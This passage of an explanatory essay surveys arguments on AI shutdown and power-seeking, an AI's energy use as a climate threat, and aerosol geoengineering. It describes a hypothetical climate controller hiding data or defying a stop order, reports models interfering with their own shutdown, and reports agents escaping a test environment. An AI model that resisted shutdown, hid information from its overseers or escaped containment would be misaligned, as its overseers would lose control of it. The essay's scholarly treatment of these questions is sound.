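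Designers also have to be careful how they get a system to accept shutdown. If they give it a bonus of 150 for every shutdown it accepts, it gains more from being shut down than from finishing its task, so it has a reason to provoke a shutdown. A penalty for interfering with shutdown would not have this effect.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) explains the philosopher Elliott Thornley's proof of a general version of this problem. An agent can leave a shutdown button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to press it. Under six assumptions about its preferences and choices, the agent will try to prevent a press if it prefers what it expects to happen without one, and will try to press the button if it prefers what it expects to happen afterward. Some designers therefore aim for a system with no preference about how long it runs.

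Thorstad questions the assumption that the agent cares only about what happens after it interferes with the button, and not about the interference itself. Thorstad's dog, for example, would rather eat something foul than leave it, but drops it when asked. An AI system could likewise prefer to carry on when nobody objects and to stop when somebody does.

A request to stop is also evidence that continuing could be harmful. Suppose a controller cares about people, still values finishing at 100, and takes the governments' order as a sign of a 10% chance of disaster, which it values at −1,000. Carrying on is then worth (0.9 × 100) − (0.1 × 1,000) = −10, which is worse than stopping, so the controller would accept the order without any special rule about obedience.

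This works only if the controller cares about what worries the governments, such as failed harvests. Thorstad replies that anyone who expects systems not to care about such things needs to argue for that view.

An AI controlling a cooling programme could have a good reason to object to being stopped. Suddenly ending a strong programme would cause rapid warming, so a controller that warned of this and proposed a slower wind-down would be doing its job. It would be resisting in a worrying way if it hid measurements or kept the aircraft flying after being told to stop.

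### Counting goals

The calculation requires knowing something about what the system values. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) looked for a result that would hold for goals in general.

They describe the world as a finite set of *states*. In each state the agent can take certain actions, each of which leads to other states with known probabilities. A *reward function* gives every state a number. A *policy* is a rule for what to do in each state, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible over time. The discount rate, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that determines how much later rewards count. When γ is close to 1, rewards in the distant future count almost as much as rewards now.

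Each policy an agent could follow produces a pattern of visits to states, and the patterns it can produce from a given state are its options there. An agent in a shutdown state has only one option, which is to stay there forever.

Turner and colleagues define the *power* of a state as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

power of s = ((1 − γ) ÷ γ) × average of (V*(s) − R(s))

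V*(s) is the most reward the agent can collect starting from state s. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for s itself, because the agent is already there and cannot influence it. The factor in front stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. Power here means a general ability to reach goals and need not involve authority over anyone.

Suppose a system can either accept shutdown, which is permanent, or continue and then choose one of three other end states to remain in. Assume that it cares only about where it ends up, and that the rewards of the four end states are independent draws from the same continuous distribution. Each state is equally likely to have the highest reward, so there is a 3/4 chance that the system must continue to reach the best one. If the rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw, while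 the point where the system chooses among the other three has a power of 3/4, the average of the best of three draws.

Turner and colleagues rely on counting, so they do not need to assume that rewards are random. Any four different numbers, such as 9, 5, 3 and 1, can be assigned to the four final states in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the highest number in six of them, and one of the other states gets it in the remaining 18. They use this kind of count to define "most" reward functions. Roughly, they prove that if one action leaves an agent with all the options of another action under different labels, plus extra ones, then at least as many rearrangements of any reward function favour the first action as favour the second.

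"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" includes a result about shutdown for agents that maximise average reward over an unlimited future. For most reward functions, such an agent does best by not ending up in any one particular state it can never leave, and shutdown is usually such a state. In the paper's Pac-Man example, the game stays on its final screen after a ghost catches the player, whereas a surviving player can still reach thousands of other outcomes. Staying alive is therefore optimal for most reward functions, although few of them resemble the game's real score.

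Keeping options open can also lead an agent to avoid damage. Turner and colleagues note that optimal policies will tend not to break a vase immediately, because breaking it permanently reduces the agent's options. But the box-moving robot in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* knocks over a vase because the vase is irrelevant to its particular goal.

The theorems cover optimal policies in finite worlds that the agent can fully observe, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that real systems are rarely optimal. They also note that designers try to choose good reward functions, so the rearrangements are not equally likely in practice. They conjecture that far-sighted optimal systems would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents, but say they do not yet formally understand when power-seeking policies disempower others.

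Continuing is less likely to be the better choice if it carries a penalty. In the small case with uniform rewards, a penalty of c makes the chance 1 − c − (1 − c⁴) ÷ 4. This is 75% with no penalty, 50% when the penalty is a quarter of the full range of rewards, and 27% when it is half.

### How strong the pull is

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow distinguishes what would be valuable to have from what would be rational to pursue. A billion dollars would help with most people's aims, but few people try to get it, because the attempt would take too much time and would probably fail. Likewise, a superintelligent system whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would be foolish to gather resources first, since that would delay the milk. Gallow thinks that writers on AI risk have neglected these drawbacks.

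Gallow assumes, for the sake of argument, that an AI's desires are a random sample of all possible desires. Even then, rationality favours only three kinds of choice: those that leave less to chance, those that preserve the agent's desires, and those that give it more choices later. Gallow finds no better than even odds that the agent will act to promote its own survival, and the same goes for improving its intelligence, developing technology or acquiring resources. Gallow concludes that the three biases give at best weak support to the view that a superintelligent machine would probably lead to catastrophe.

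The small case shows how even odds of survival and odds of three in four can both be right. If continuing led automatically to a single end state, that state and shutdown would be equally likely to be better. Continuing has the advantage only because it allows a later choice among three end states. Gallow accepts that in particular decisions, surviving can also keep later choices open, and a climate controller with decades of monthly decisions ahead of it looks like such a case.

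*The Veto Variable* (2026) replies to Gallow by deriving the direction of the bias from premises about an agent's persistence, without assuming that goals are random. It concedes that the size of the bias is an open question.

Christian Tarsney, another philosopher, defends part of the thesis in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025). The paper considers agents that maximise expected utility and have random goals. Each choice leaves such an agent able to bring about some set of *lotteries*, or probability distributions over final outcomes. If one choice leaves the agent with all the lotteries that another would, plus some others, the agent is more likely than not to prefer the larger set. If the larger set extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, the agent is practically certain to prefer it and will accept some risk to get it.

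Tarsney applies this to survival. An agent that still exists could usually get the same result as if it had been destroyed and couldn't act, simply by choosing to do nothing, and it also has other options. Tarsney says this is an idealisation. For instance, governments might treat an idle climate controller differently from one they had dismantled.

Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proves that many such choices cannot be ranked by power without knowing what the agent wants. For example, a controller that defied an order to stop might keep its aircraft but lose the support of the governments that supply its fuel. The claim that agents with almost any goal tend to seek power is more useful for predicting the behaviour of agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power, so it fits an imagined superintelligence better than a supervised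 system running one programme.

### From wanting power to causing a catastrophe

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad breaks the argument into three claims:

1. Power would help agents to reach many different goals.
2. Many intelligent agents are likely to pursue power.
3. They are likely to pursue it so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

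Thorstad accepts that money would serve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. Most people want a salary, but few rob banks and almost nobody tries to rule the world. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) makes the related objection that convergence arguments tend to assume an agent with one overriding goal, whereas living things have to compromise between several.

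Thorstad adds that avoiding shutdown does not entail disempowering people. The claim that an AI would resist shutdown is usually made in reply to those who say that people could simply switch a dangerous system off, so it assumes that the system is already dangerous. An agent with power in Turner and colleagues' sense is well placed to achieve its goals, but those goals might be to help people or save whales. Gallow's work suggests that disempowering people could even reduce an agent's options, by leaving it with fewer others to interact with.

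Thorstad also criticises the method of predicting behaviour by counting states. Thorstad's example replaces the shutdown state with *Dreamland*, a large network of harmless states where the system counts sheep and which it can never leave. If nine Dreamland states replaced shutdown in the small case, the best of the twelve final states would lie in Dreamland three times in four. Someone who trusts the count should then expect most systems to enter Dreamland and stay there, which would be an easy solution. They could reply that a sensible system would regard all nine states as much the same, but they would then have given up counting states as a guide to behaviour.

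Thorstad's other objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, not on rearrangements of them. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but that does not mean he nearly became one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list would increase the number of rearrangements that make him a criminal, but it would not make any of them a likely result of his upbringing.

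Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried to make the theorem more applicable to trained systems. As Thorstad explains, they assume that a system is equally likely to learn any reward function that gives the right behaviour in training. In unfamiliar situations, far more of these functions favour avoiding shutdown than favour accepting it. Thorstad replies that training carries over to new cases, so a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake, for example, is also unlikely to steal an albino one.

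These are strong objections to counting goals, but they don't change whether an AI with a particular goal would gain by resisting shutdown. If governments have trained a climate controller to keep the temperature down, shutdown would interfere with that goal, however many other goals are possible. Whether the controller would resist depends on how much it cares about other things.

Defenders of the wider argument also tend to start from misaligned systems rather than random goals. Joe Carlsmith's argument has six steps: (1) by 2070, it will be possible to build powerful systems that act on plans; (2) there will be strong incentives to build them; (3) aligned systems will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy; (4) some of the misaligned systems will seek power over people; (5) the problem will grow until humanity has lost all power; and (6) that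 will be a catastrophe. In a passage Tarsney quotes, Carlsmith writes that power is useful for accomplishing objectives "almost by definition", so a system with problematic objectives will generally have an incentive to gain it, other things equal.

Thorstad's bank example shows that the argument depends heavily on other things being equal. A defender of the argument can reply that an AI will have scruples about robbing banks only if developers instil them through training, which may fail in ways that are difficult to see.

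Thorstad finds the same basic argument in work by Leonard Dung and by Richard Ngo and Adam Bales. Ngo and Bales worry about goals that produce good behaviour in training and bad behaviour elsewhere. In one experiment, an agent that had learned to open chests with keys collected keys and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful. They add that complex systems are hard to interpret, and that a system with bad goals may have reason to hide them. Thorstad replies that the key collector was a very simple program, and that no known example is nearly as misaligned as the argument requires.

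Tarsney's more cautious defence is that if most possible goals make power useful, and nobody can reliably check which goal a system has learned, developers should not be extremely confident before release that they have trained the tendency out. Tarsney is unsure how hard it will be to remove such tendencies reliably.

Nobody has shown that AI systems trained in realistic ways will care so little about people that they would disempower humanity to reach a goal. The weaker claim that power would help an AI reach its goal is easy to defend, and Tarsney has shown that some agents will pursue power under idealised conditions. Some current models have also interfered with their own shutdown in experiments.

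Damage to the climate might require nothing so extreme, only that a harmful programme continues for some years after people would have stopped it. A controller's objective might include a penalty of 1,000 for overthrowing a government but only 2 for withholding a rainfall report. That controller would never attempt a coup, but it would still withhold the report in the example of the governments' vote.

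## How an AI's use of energy and materials could damage the environment

In the running example, governments give the system a goal about the climate. A system could also alter the climate while pursuing an unrelated goal, because energy, materials and computers help with almost any goal, and using them on a huge scale changes the planet. In a famous example, an AI's only goal is to settle the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the prime numbers. The problem is too hard for its computers, so it turns the Earth into more of them, and everyone dies. Writers usually credit the idea to Marvin Minsky, a founder of the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, although *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe*, an entry on the website Alignment Forum, says only that it may have come from him. In the entry's version, the AI uses up the whole solar system.

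On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026), in the newsletter Understanding AI, reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day. The work took about six weeks, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

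The proof contradicts one assumption in Minsky's example, that the problem would need vastly more computing power than people had. It hardly tests the rest, because Alpöge chose the approach and Claude had no factories that could turn materials into computers. The example also avoids this assumption if the goal has no end, such as finding ever larger primes.

An earlier attempt was closer to Minsky's situation because it failed. When Anthropic asked Claude to tackle the hypothesis earlier in 2026, the model produced only a partial result, offered to write it up and recommended that a human number theorist check it. Other systems have reacted worse to tasks they could not do. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, investigated an incident in which OpenAI accidentally gave its agents impossible tasks, and hundreds of the agents broke out of their test environment and into outside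 computers.

We can learn more about AI's competence from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, called the hypothesis "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI" in a post quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Yudkowsky expects the same methods to work on anything people can definitely test, including the design of better AI. Understanding AI also considers the possibility that this kind of intelligence doesn't extend far beyond mathematics and programming. If so, the proof is weak evidence that an AI could run mines and power stations.

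### Boiling the oceans

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made a broader version of Minsky's argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares summarised it on the podcast Clearer Thinking by saying that if AI systems don't care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect."

On the book's website, in *To a powerful AI, wouldn’t preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an AI would start out on Earth, where it could boil off the oceans to cool its computers. It could also turn the planet's matter into probes and send them to other stars.

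*But why would the AI kill us?* adds that an AI could burn living things as fuel. It says a square metre of living matter holds about ten times the energy of one day's sunlight on that area, though this figure was given from memory and not checked. If it is right, burning a forest would give an AI a one-time gain equal to about ten days of sunlight on the same land. Plants and animals are in more danger from an AI that wants the land they live on or makes the planet too hot.

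Almost all the energy people use ends up as heat. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, put the world's energy use at 633 exajoules a year, or about 20 terawatts. Spread over the Earth's surface, that is 0.04 watts per square metre. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, reach the same figure and compare it with the 2.7 watts per square metre of heating from the greenhouse gases people have emitted. Waste heat is therefore a negligible part of global warming today.

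It would not be negligible if energy use grew a thousandfold, to about 39 watts per square metre. A planet radiates heat in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature, so it warms until it radiates as much as it takes in. Balbi and Lingam's formula for the warming can be written as:

warming = T × [(1 + Q ÷ S)^(1/4) − 1]

T is the Earth's average surface temperature, 288 kelvin (15 °C). Q is the added heat, and S is the sunlight the Earth absorbs, about 238 watts per square metre. If Q is 39 watts per square metre, the warming is about 11 °C. A linear approximation, which works well for small amounts of heat, gives 12 °C.

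The actual warming would probably be greater, because the formula leaves out feedbacks such as the loss of reflective ice. It gives only 0.8 °C for today's greenhouse heating, which is less than the world has already warmed.

The table shows how long energy use would take to reach several levels at different growth rates. Energy use has grown by an average of about 2% a year in the industrial era. Nachtrieb and Smith base their 15% rate on the recent growth in data centres' electricity use. The last column uses an estimate for fully automated industry, given later.

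| Energy use, compared with today | Eventual warming | Years at 1% growth | Years at 2% | Years at 15% | Years if it doubles annually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 times | 0.8 °C | 430 | 210 | 30 | 6 |
| 520 times | 6 °C | 630 | 320 | 45 | 9 |
| 1,000 times | 11 °C | 690 | 350 | 49 | 10 |
| 4,400 times | 42 °C | 840 | 420 | 60 | 12 |
| 11,000 times | 85 °C | 940 | 470 | 67 | 13 |

Balbi and Lingam cite research suggesting that rapid warming of about 6 °C could cause a global collapse of biodiversity, and that 12 °C could make large parts of the Earth too hot for people. At around 42 °C of warming, the planet could start losing its water to space. The last row of the table shows the energy use that would raise the average temperature to 100 °C. Nachtrieb and Smith calculate a higher figure, 22,000 times today's energy use, because they leave out the natural greenhouse effect. If energy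 use grows exponentially, it would reach their figure one doubling later.

The 15% column probably makes the problem look too urgent. Data centres used only 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, and Nachtrieb and Smith don't expect AI's demand to match the rest of the world's until around 2050. Before then, total energy use would grow much more slowly than 15% a year.

The oceans would also take time to heat. Heating all the seawater to 100 °C would take roughly 5.5 × 10²⁶ joules, and evaporating it would take almost six times as much again. If energy use doubled every year and all of it heated the sea, the water would reach 100 °C after about 19 years and would all have evaporated after 22. If growth stopped at a thousand times today's energy use, the oceans would never boil.

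### Fusion, sunlight and space

Based on Nachtrieb and Smith's estimate of the remaining coal, oil, gas and uranium, an AI using energy at a thousand times today's rate would exhaust them in about a year. The heat released would warm the oceans by about a tenth of a degree. The carbon dioxide from burning the coal, oil and gas would do far more damage than the heat would.

Fusing deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen found in seawater, could supply more than twenty million times as much energy as those four fuels combined. That is enough to boil away the oceans about 4,000 times over. The threat to the oceans therefore depends on fusion power, which companies are still trying to make commercial.

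Solar power has a smaller effect, because most of the sunlight that panels collect would have warmed the Earth anyway. Zhu and Zhu (2026) therefore call it thermodynamically safe in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, but Balbi and Lingam show that it still adds some heat. Panels are usually darker than the ground they cover, so they absorb some light that the Earth would have reflected into space. The Earth reflects about 30% of sunlight, so perfectly black panels would add about 0.3 watts of heat for every watt they collected. With perfectly efficient panels, a thousandfold increase in energy use would warm the planet by about 3.5 °C, compared with 11 °C for fusion.

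Real panels would add more heat than perfectly efficient ones. If they turned a quarter of the sunlight into electricity, they would need four times the area and would add about 1.2 watts of heat for every watt of electricity. A fusion plant that turned 40% of its heat into electricity would add 2.5 watts. The warming from solar power also has a limit. Covering the entire planet with perfectly black panels would warm it by about 27 °C, which would be catastrophic but wouldn't boil the oceans.

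The more immediate problem with panels is the space they take up. Even if there were no clouds, supplying a hundred times today's energy use with panels of that quality would take about a sixth of the world's land, which is more than farmers use for crops. Waste heat from the same amount of fusion power would cause only about 1.2 °C of warming. Supplying a thousand times today's energy use would take more panels than would fit on all the land. An AI indifferent to wildlife could therefore destroy most habitats before its waste heat mattered much.

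Heat released by industry in space does not warm the Earth. Balbi and Lingam note that moving industry there would let a civilisation use far more energy than its planet could tolerate. Sending the energy back to Earth would undo the benefit, because it would end up as heat there.

Machines are hard to cool in space. Zhu and Zhu explain that a vacuum is a good insulator, so machines there can lose heat only by radiating it, and gigawatts of computing would need radiators several square kilometres in size. A flat radiator at 27 °C emits about 900 watts per square metre from its two faces combined. At that rate, an industry using a thousand times today's energy use would need about 22 million square kilometres of radiators, nearly the area of North America. The rocket launches would also heat the Earth.

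Nachtrieb and Smith, one of whom works for the rocket company Blue Origin, regard collecting solar energy in space as the obvious next step if AI's energy demand keeps growing. By their figures, energy use could double about 44 times before it reached the Sun's entire output. The first ten doublings, if powered by fusion on the ground, would make much of the Earth uninhabitable. An AI that moved its industry into space early would therefore give up only a small part of its eventual growth.

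### How fast AI-run industry could grow

Energy use has never doubled every year, but economists and physicists have begun to ask whether it could if machines did all the work. Trammell and Korinek (2023) review economic models in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* and conclude that fully automating production would greatly speed up economic growth, because machines could then build more machines. Automating research alone might not have this effect.

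In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) argues that industrial growth is limited today because firms can build more machines but cannot manufacture more workers. If AI and robots supplied the labour, that limit would disappear, and a group of factories that could build a complete copy of itself in a year would double every year.

To estimate how long the copying would take, Binder used US government tables that record what each of 398 industries buys from the others. In his series *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he adds data on the equipment each industry needs and how quickly it wears out. He calculates that an economy using existing technology could double in about a year at the fastest, if it reinvested everything it produced. In a later part of the series, he considers changes such as cheaper, shorter-lived equipment and estimates that the doubling time could fall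 to between four and eight months.

These are maximum rates, and a real economy would grow more slowly if people consumed part of the output or kept industry off some of the land. An economy that ran on solar panels also couldn't double in less time than its panels took to generate the energy used to make them.

If industry kept using existing technology, its energy use would rise roughly in step with output. If output doubled every year, industry would use up all the coal, oil, gas and uranium in under ten years, and solar power could not support enough growth to boil the oceans. Binder's estimate therefore makes rapid damage to land and climate look physically possible, but boiling the oceans would also require a fusion industry that could grow just as quickly.

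### Would anything stop it?

Growth could slow long before it reached these limits. Nachtrieb and Smith list possible reasons, including higher electricity prices, more efficient computers and a shortage of human writing for training. Zhu and Zhu suggest that AI could even reduce total energy use for a while, for example by finding better routes for the more than 40,000 large ships at sea. But they expect that an unconstrained autonomous AI economy would expand until it used more energy than it saved.

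High energy prices restrain companies that have to make a profit, but they would do less to restrain an AI that had taken control of power stations. But as long as AI systems depend on customers, suppliers and planning permission, people have many chances to limit the damage.

Binder is less confident that they would use them. In Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth*, an interview published in 2026, he argues that output could double roughly every year even under heavy regulation, that scarce raw materials are not a hard barrier, and that competition makes restraint unstable. A country that chose to grow slowly might fall behind its rivals in military strength. But countries could protect the environment without giving up growth altogether, by agreeing to keep industry out of certain habitats or to put its most energy-intensive parts in space.

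If several AI systems developed gradually, one of them would be less likely to take over the planet suddenly. People would have time to notice early damage and respond, and each system would have to contend with the others before seizing land or fuel. But this competition would not necessarily protect the environment, because rivals that share a resource may use it up faster than a single owner would, as fishing fleets have often done. If none of the systems cared about people, an agreement among them might ignore people's interests.

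A further objection is that a powerful AI could spare the Earth and lose almost nothing, because the Earth receives only about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the AI would still need a reason to give up even that much. You could easily keep a pile of 41 stones at home, but you probably don't. In a 2024 post, Yudkowsky made the same point with money. The same fraction of the businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77, and Arnault will not send you $77 just because he can afford it.

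Yudkowsky and Soares also think that sparing the Earth would take some effort. An AI might build a *Dyson swarm*, a vast number of solar collectors orbiting the Sun. It would have to leave a moving gap so that sunlight could reach the Earth, and aim the collectors' waste heat elsewhere. They also argue that waiting to use the Earth would delay the AI, and that distant galaxies would move out of reach in the meantime. This loss would matter only to an AI whose goal gave it a use for other galaxies.

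The comparison with Arnault is weaker than it looks. Rich people ignore most requests because they receive so many, but some give large sums to causes they care about only moderately, and the AI would have only one Earth to spare. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that an AI that cared even a little might spare it, but they think it probably would not care at all, or would care in a way that harmed people. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who run a company that their critics accuse of endangering the world, wrote that a book titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* should be full of evidence. The stones example shows that people leave many things undone that would take little effort, but not that a system trained on human writing would care as little about people as people do about stones.

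The sacrifice involved in sparing the Earth would also shrink as an AI expanded into space. While all its factories were still on the ground, leaving the land and oceans alone would mean giving up most of the resources it could use. Once it had collectors all around the Sun, the Earth would be only a tiny fraction of those resources. The danger would therefore be greatest early on, when even an AI that cared slightly about people might decide that sparing them meant giving up too much.

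An AI that stayed on Earth might eventually need to control the climate for its own purposes. Balbi and Lingam mention that a civilisation could offset its waste heat by blocking sunlight, for instance with particles in the atmosphere. If it used a thousand times as much energy as humanity does today, it would have to block about a sixth of the sunlight that the Earth now absorbs, leaving less for crops and for its own solar panels.

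## What geoengineering does to the climate and what can go wrong

An AI that blocked a sixth of the sunlight the Earth absorbs would go far beyond anything people have proposed. Blocking about 0.5% would offset 1 °C of warming. The best-studied way to block sunlight is stratospheric aerosol injection, which the climate controller in the running example uses. Most of what scientists know about its effects comes from volcanic eruptions and a small number of climate models.

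### From sulfur dioxide to a cooler surface

*Solar radiation modification* (2025), a briefing from the Royal Society, the UK's national academy of sciences, describes how aircraft would carry sulfur dioxide into the stratosphere, which begins about 8 km up near the poles and 20 km up in the tropics. Over roughly a month, the gas reacts with hydroxyl, a very reactive combination of oxygen and hydrogen, and turns into sulfuric acid. The acid condenses into droplets less than a thousandth of a millimetre across. These scatter sunlight well, so a little more of it goes back into space and the surface cools.

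The droplets last about a year in the stratosphere, long enough for winds to spread them over a whole hemisphere, whereas rain would wash them out of the lower atmosphere within days or weeks. They seldom cross into the other hemisphere unless the aircraft release the gas near the equator. Extra gas brings diminishing returns because it makes the droplets larger, and larger droplets reflect less light per tonne and fall sooner. Simulations suggest that this becomes important somewhere above 10 to 20 million tonnes of sulfur dioxide a year.

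Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines provided a natural test when it erupted in 1991. It put an estimated 10 to 18 million tonnes of sulfur dioxide into the stratosphere, and by mid-1992 the world was 0.3 to 0.5 °C cooler. Models suggest that keeping the world 1 °C cooler would take about one Pinatubo a year, or 8 to 16 million tonnes. The single eruption cooled the planet less because its droplets fell out before the oceans, which respond slowly, had cooled very far. If each aircraft carried 15 tonnes, annual injections would take about 1,800 flights a day, nearly three times the number of take-offs at London's Heathrow airport.

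After the eruption, less rain fell on land and rivers carried less water. Climate models reproduce both effects, which is good evidence that their basic physics is right. But one eruption shows little about the effects of decades of injection. Land cools much faster than the sea after a sudden pulse of droplets, so the pattern of cooling differs from what a steady programme would produce. The pulse also ends too soon to show how sustained injection would affect slow natural cycles such as El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific.

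### Clouds, plankton and mirrors

*Marine cloud brightening* would use ships to spray fine sea salt into low clouds over the ocean. Water condenses on the salt, giving the cloud more and smaller droplets, which reflect more sunlight. Ship exhaust already has this effect and leaves bright streaks visible to satellites. The salt lasts only days, so operators could quickly reverse a mistake by stopping, but it also stays close to where it is sprayed, which makes the cooling patchy. The main physical risk is that this patchy cooling would shift winds and rainfall in distant places. In some conditions the salt could even darken the clouds. When researchers ran nearly identical simulations in three climate models, the effect per tonne of salt differed by a factor of about 17.

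*Ocean iron fertilisation* removes carbon dioxide rather than reflecting sunlight. In some parts of the ocean, plankton have plenty of other nutrients but too little iron. Adding iron makes them multiply and take up carbon, and some of that carbon sinks when they die. Scientists have produced blooms in about a dozen small trials at sea but have struggled to show that much of the carbon stays in deep water. The main risk is to marine life, because a bloom uses up nutrients that would have fed ecosystems elsewhere, and its decay takes oxygen out of the water below.

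Mirrors in space would avoid the chemical effects of droplets because they would add nothing to the air, but recent assessments regard them as prohibitively difficult to build. Their main physical risk is a loss of rainfall, which researchers can study by dimming the Sun in a climate model. In the Geoengineering Model Intercomparison Project (GeoMIP), which began in 2011, different research groups run the same experiment on their own models. Lee, Visioni and colleagues (2026), in *G6-1.5K-SAI and G6sulfur*, cite a GeoMIP experiment that quadrupled carbon dioxide and dimmed the Sun to compensate. Global precipitation dropped to between 2% and 6% below its preindustrial level.

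### Why temperature and rainfall cannot both be restored

Worldwide, rain and snow must match evaporation, which depends on the energy that reaches the surface. Sunlight supplies much of that energy directly. Carbon dioxide warms the planet mainly by trapping infrared radiation, and it also makes the air more stable, which reduces rain. Reflecting just enough sunlight to cancel the warming reduces evaporation by more than the warming had increased it, so the world returns to its old temperature with less rain than before. *Experiments, Entrepreneurship, and Community Pushback*, Poulin's primer for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, describes this as a central finding of GeoMIP, which has produced 170 peer-reviewed publications.

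Lee and colleagues report the project's newest injection experiment, in which four models follow a middle-of-the-road path for greenhouse gas emissions. The models simulate injecting sulfur dioxide from 2035 to 2084, at an altitude of 21 km and latitudes of 30° north and 30° south. An algorithm adjusts the amount each year to keep the average temperature at about 1.5 °C above the preindustrial level. An older GeoMIP experiment simulated injections at the equator and assumed much higher greenhouse gas emissions. The table compares periods in which each programme cooled the world by about 1.4 °C. Its last row is a rough calculation that assumes rainfall changes in proportion to cooling.

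| Effect on global rain and snow | Older experiment (equator) | New experiment (30° north and south) |
|---|---|---|
| Change due to the warming | +0.05 mm a day | +0.09 mm a day |
| Change due to the injections | −0.14 mm a day | −0.11 mm a day |
| Net change | −0.09 mm a day | −0.02 mm a day |
| Cooling that would leave rainfall unchanged | 0.5 °C | 1.1 °C |

The world gets about 3 mm of rain and snow a day on average, so the net loss is about 3% in the older experiment and less than 1% in the newer one. To restore rainfall in the newer experiment, governments would have to accept about a quarter of a degree of warming, as the last row shows. Lee and colleagues warn that only part of the improvement comes from moving the injections away from the equator, and part comes from the different emissions path.

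Regional changes can be large even when the global average change is small. The heaviest tropical rain falls in a belt that moves north and south with the seasons and brings the monsoon to many regions. If a programme cooled only one hemisphere, this belt would tend to shift towards the other. Droplets confined to the northern hemisphere would therefore push rain away from the Sahel, the dry region south of the Sahara that depends on the belt's northern edge. Injecting droplets equally on both sides of the equator is meant to prevent this, and in the new experiment the belt's average position hardly moves.

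Even a balanced programme could affect the monsoons. Tang and Kemp (2024) reviewed the possible harms of injection in *A Fate Worse Than Warming?* and concluded that monsoon regions would probably get less rain under large-scale cooling. They add that the evidence concerns reflecting sunlight in general and may not fully apply to droplets in the stratosphere. Climate models also simulate monsoons poorly. The Royal Society notes that the Asian summer monsoon, which billions of people depend on, is often too weak in the models and doesn't reach far enough north.

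### Ozone and seawater

The ozone layer protects living things from ultraviolet light. Chlorine and bromine from banned refrigerants and similar chemicals are still in the stratosphere, mostly in forms that don't destroy ozone. Reactions on the surface of sulfuric acid droplets turn some of this chlorine and bromine back into forms that do. The droplets also warm the stratosphere, which changes the winds that carry ozone around the world.

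Bednarz, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *Stratospheric ozone projections under sulfur-based stratospheric aerosol injection*, examined three of the models in the new GeoMIP experiment. In all three, injections left the world with 1% to 2% less ozone. The losses were larger over Antarctica in spring, averaging 33, 16 and 15 Dobson units in the three models between 2045 and 2064. For comparison, the world average for ozone overhead is about 300 units. Over the following 20 years, the loss per degree of cooling fell by at least half because less chlorine and bromine remained. Starting later would therefore do less damage to ozone, although the world would be warmer in the meantime.

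The best place to inject depends on which harm people most want to avoid. In related simulations with a single model, injecting at the equator increased global ozone by 5.5 units per degree of cooling, while injecting near the poles reduced it by 2.8. Injecting at 30° north and south also reduced it, so the choice that looks better for rainfall is worse for ozone.

According to the information website SRM360, international assessments suggest that sulfate injection could delay the ozone layer's recovery by decades without causing depletion on the scale of the original ozone crisis.

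Reflecting sunlight leaves carbon dioxide in the air, so the ocean would keep absorbing it and becoming more acidic. The ocean surface is already about 30% more acidic than before industrialisation. A climate controller could keep the average temperature exactly on target for a century while corals and shellfish found it increasingly hard to build their skeletons and shells, because its proxy objective doesn't measure acidity.

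### How far the models agree

In the last 20 years of the new GeoMIP experiment, cooling the world by 1.4 °C took an average of 12.5 million tonnes of sulfur dioxide a year across the models. The amount varied by more than a fifth either side of that average, mainly because the models projected different amounts of warming to offset. The cooling from each million tonnes a year varied little between models, at 0.11 ± 0.01 °C.

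That agreement arises from differences that happen to cancel out. Two of the models produce a thicker haze from each tonne but get less cooling from a given thickness, and the other two do the opposite. All four also represent droplets in similar ways, and their developers checked them against the same eruption, Pinatubo. Lee and colleagues therefore caution that the agreement may not mean the models are right. Earlier comparisons found a wider spread. When five models each simulated injecting 20 million tonnes a year, the strongest reduction in the Earth's energy intake was two and a half times the weakest. *Should we block some sunlight to cool the planet?* (Roberts 2026), a podcast interview with the head of the research nonprofit Reflective, also describes a factor-of-two disagreement about the basic physics of the droplets.

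The models disagree even more about particular regions. Under warming alone, the tropical rain over the Pacific shifts south in one model, north in another, and toward the equator from both sides in a third. The injections offset some of these changes, make others worse and add new ones. In all the models, the injections reduce rain and snow at middle and high latitudes, roughly cancelling the increase from warming. Because the models agree there, their projections can be trusted more for countries like Canada than for tropical countries like Nigeria.

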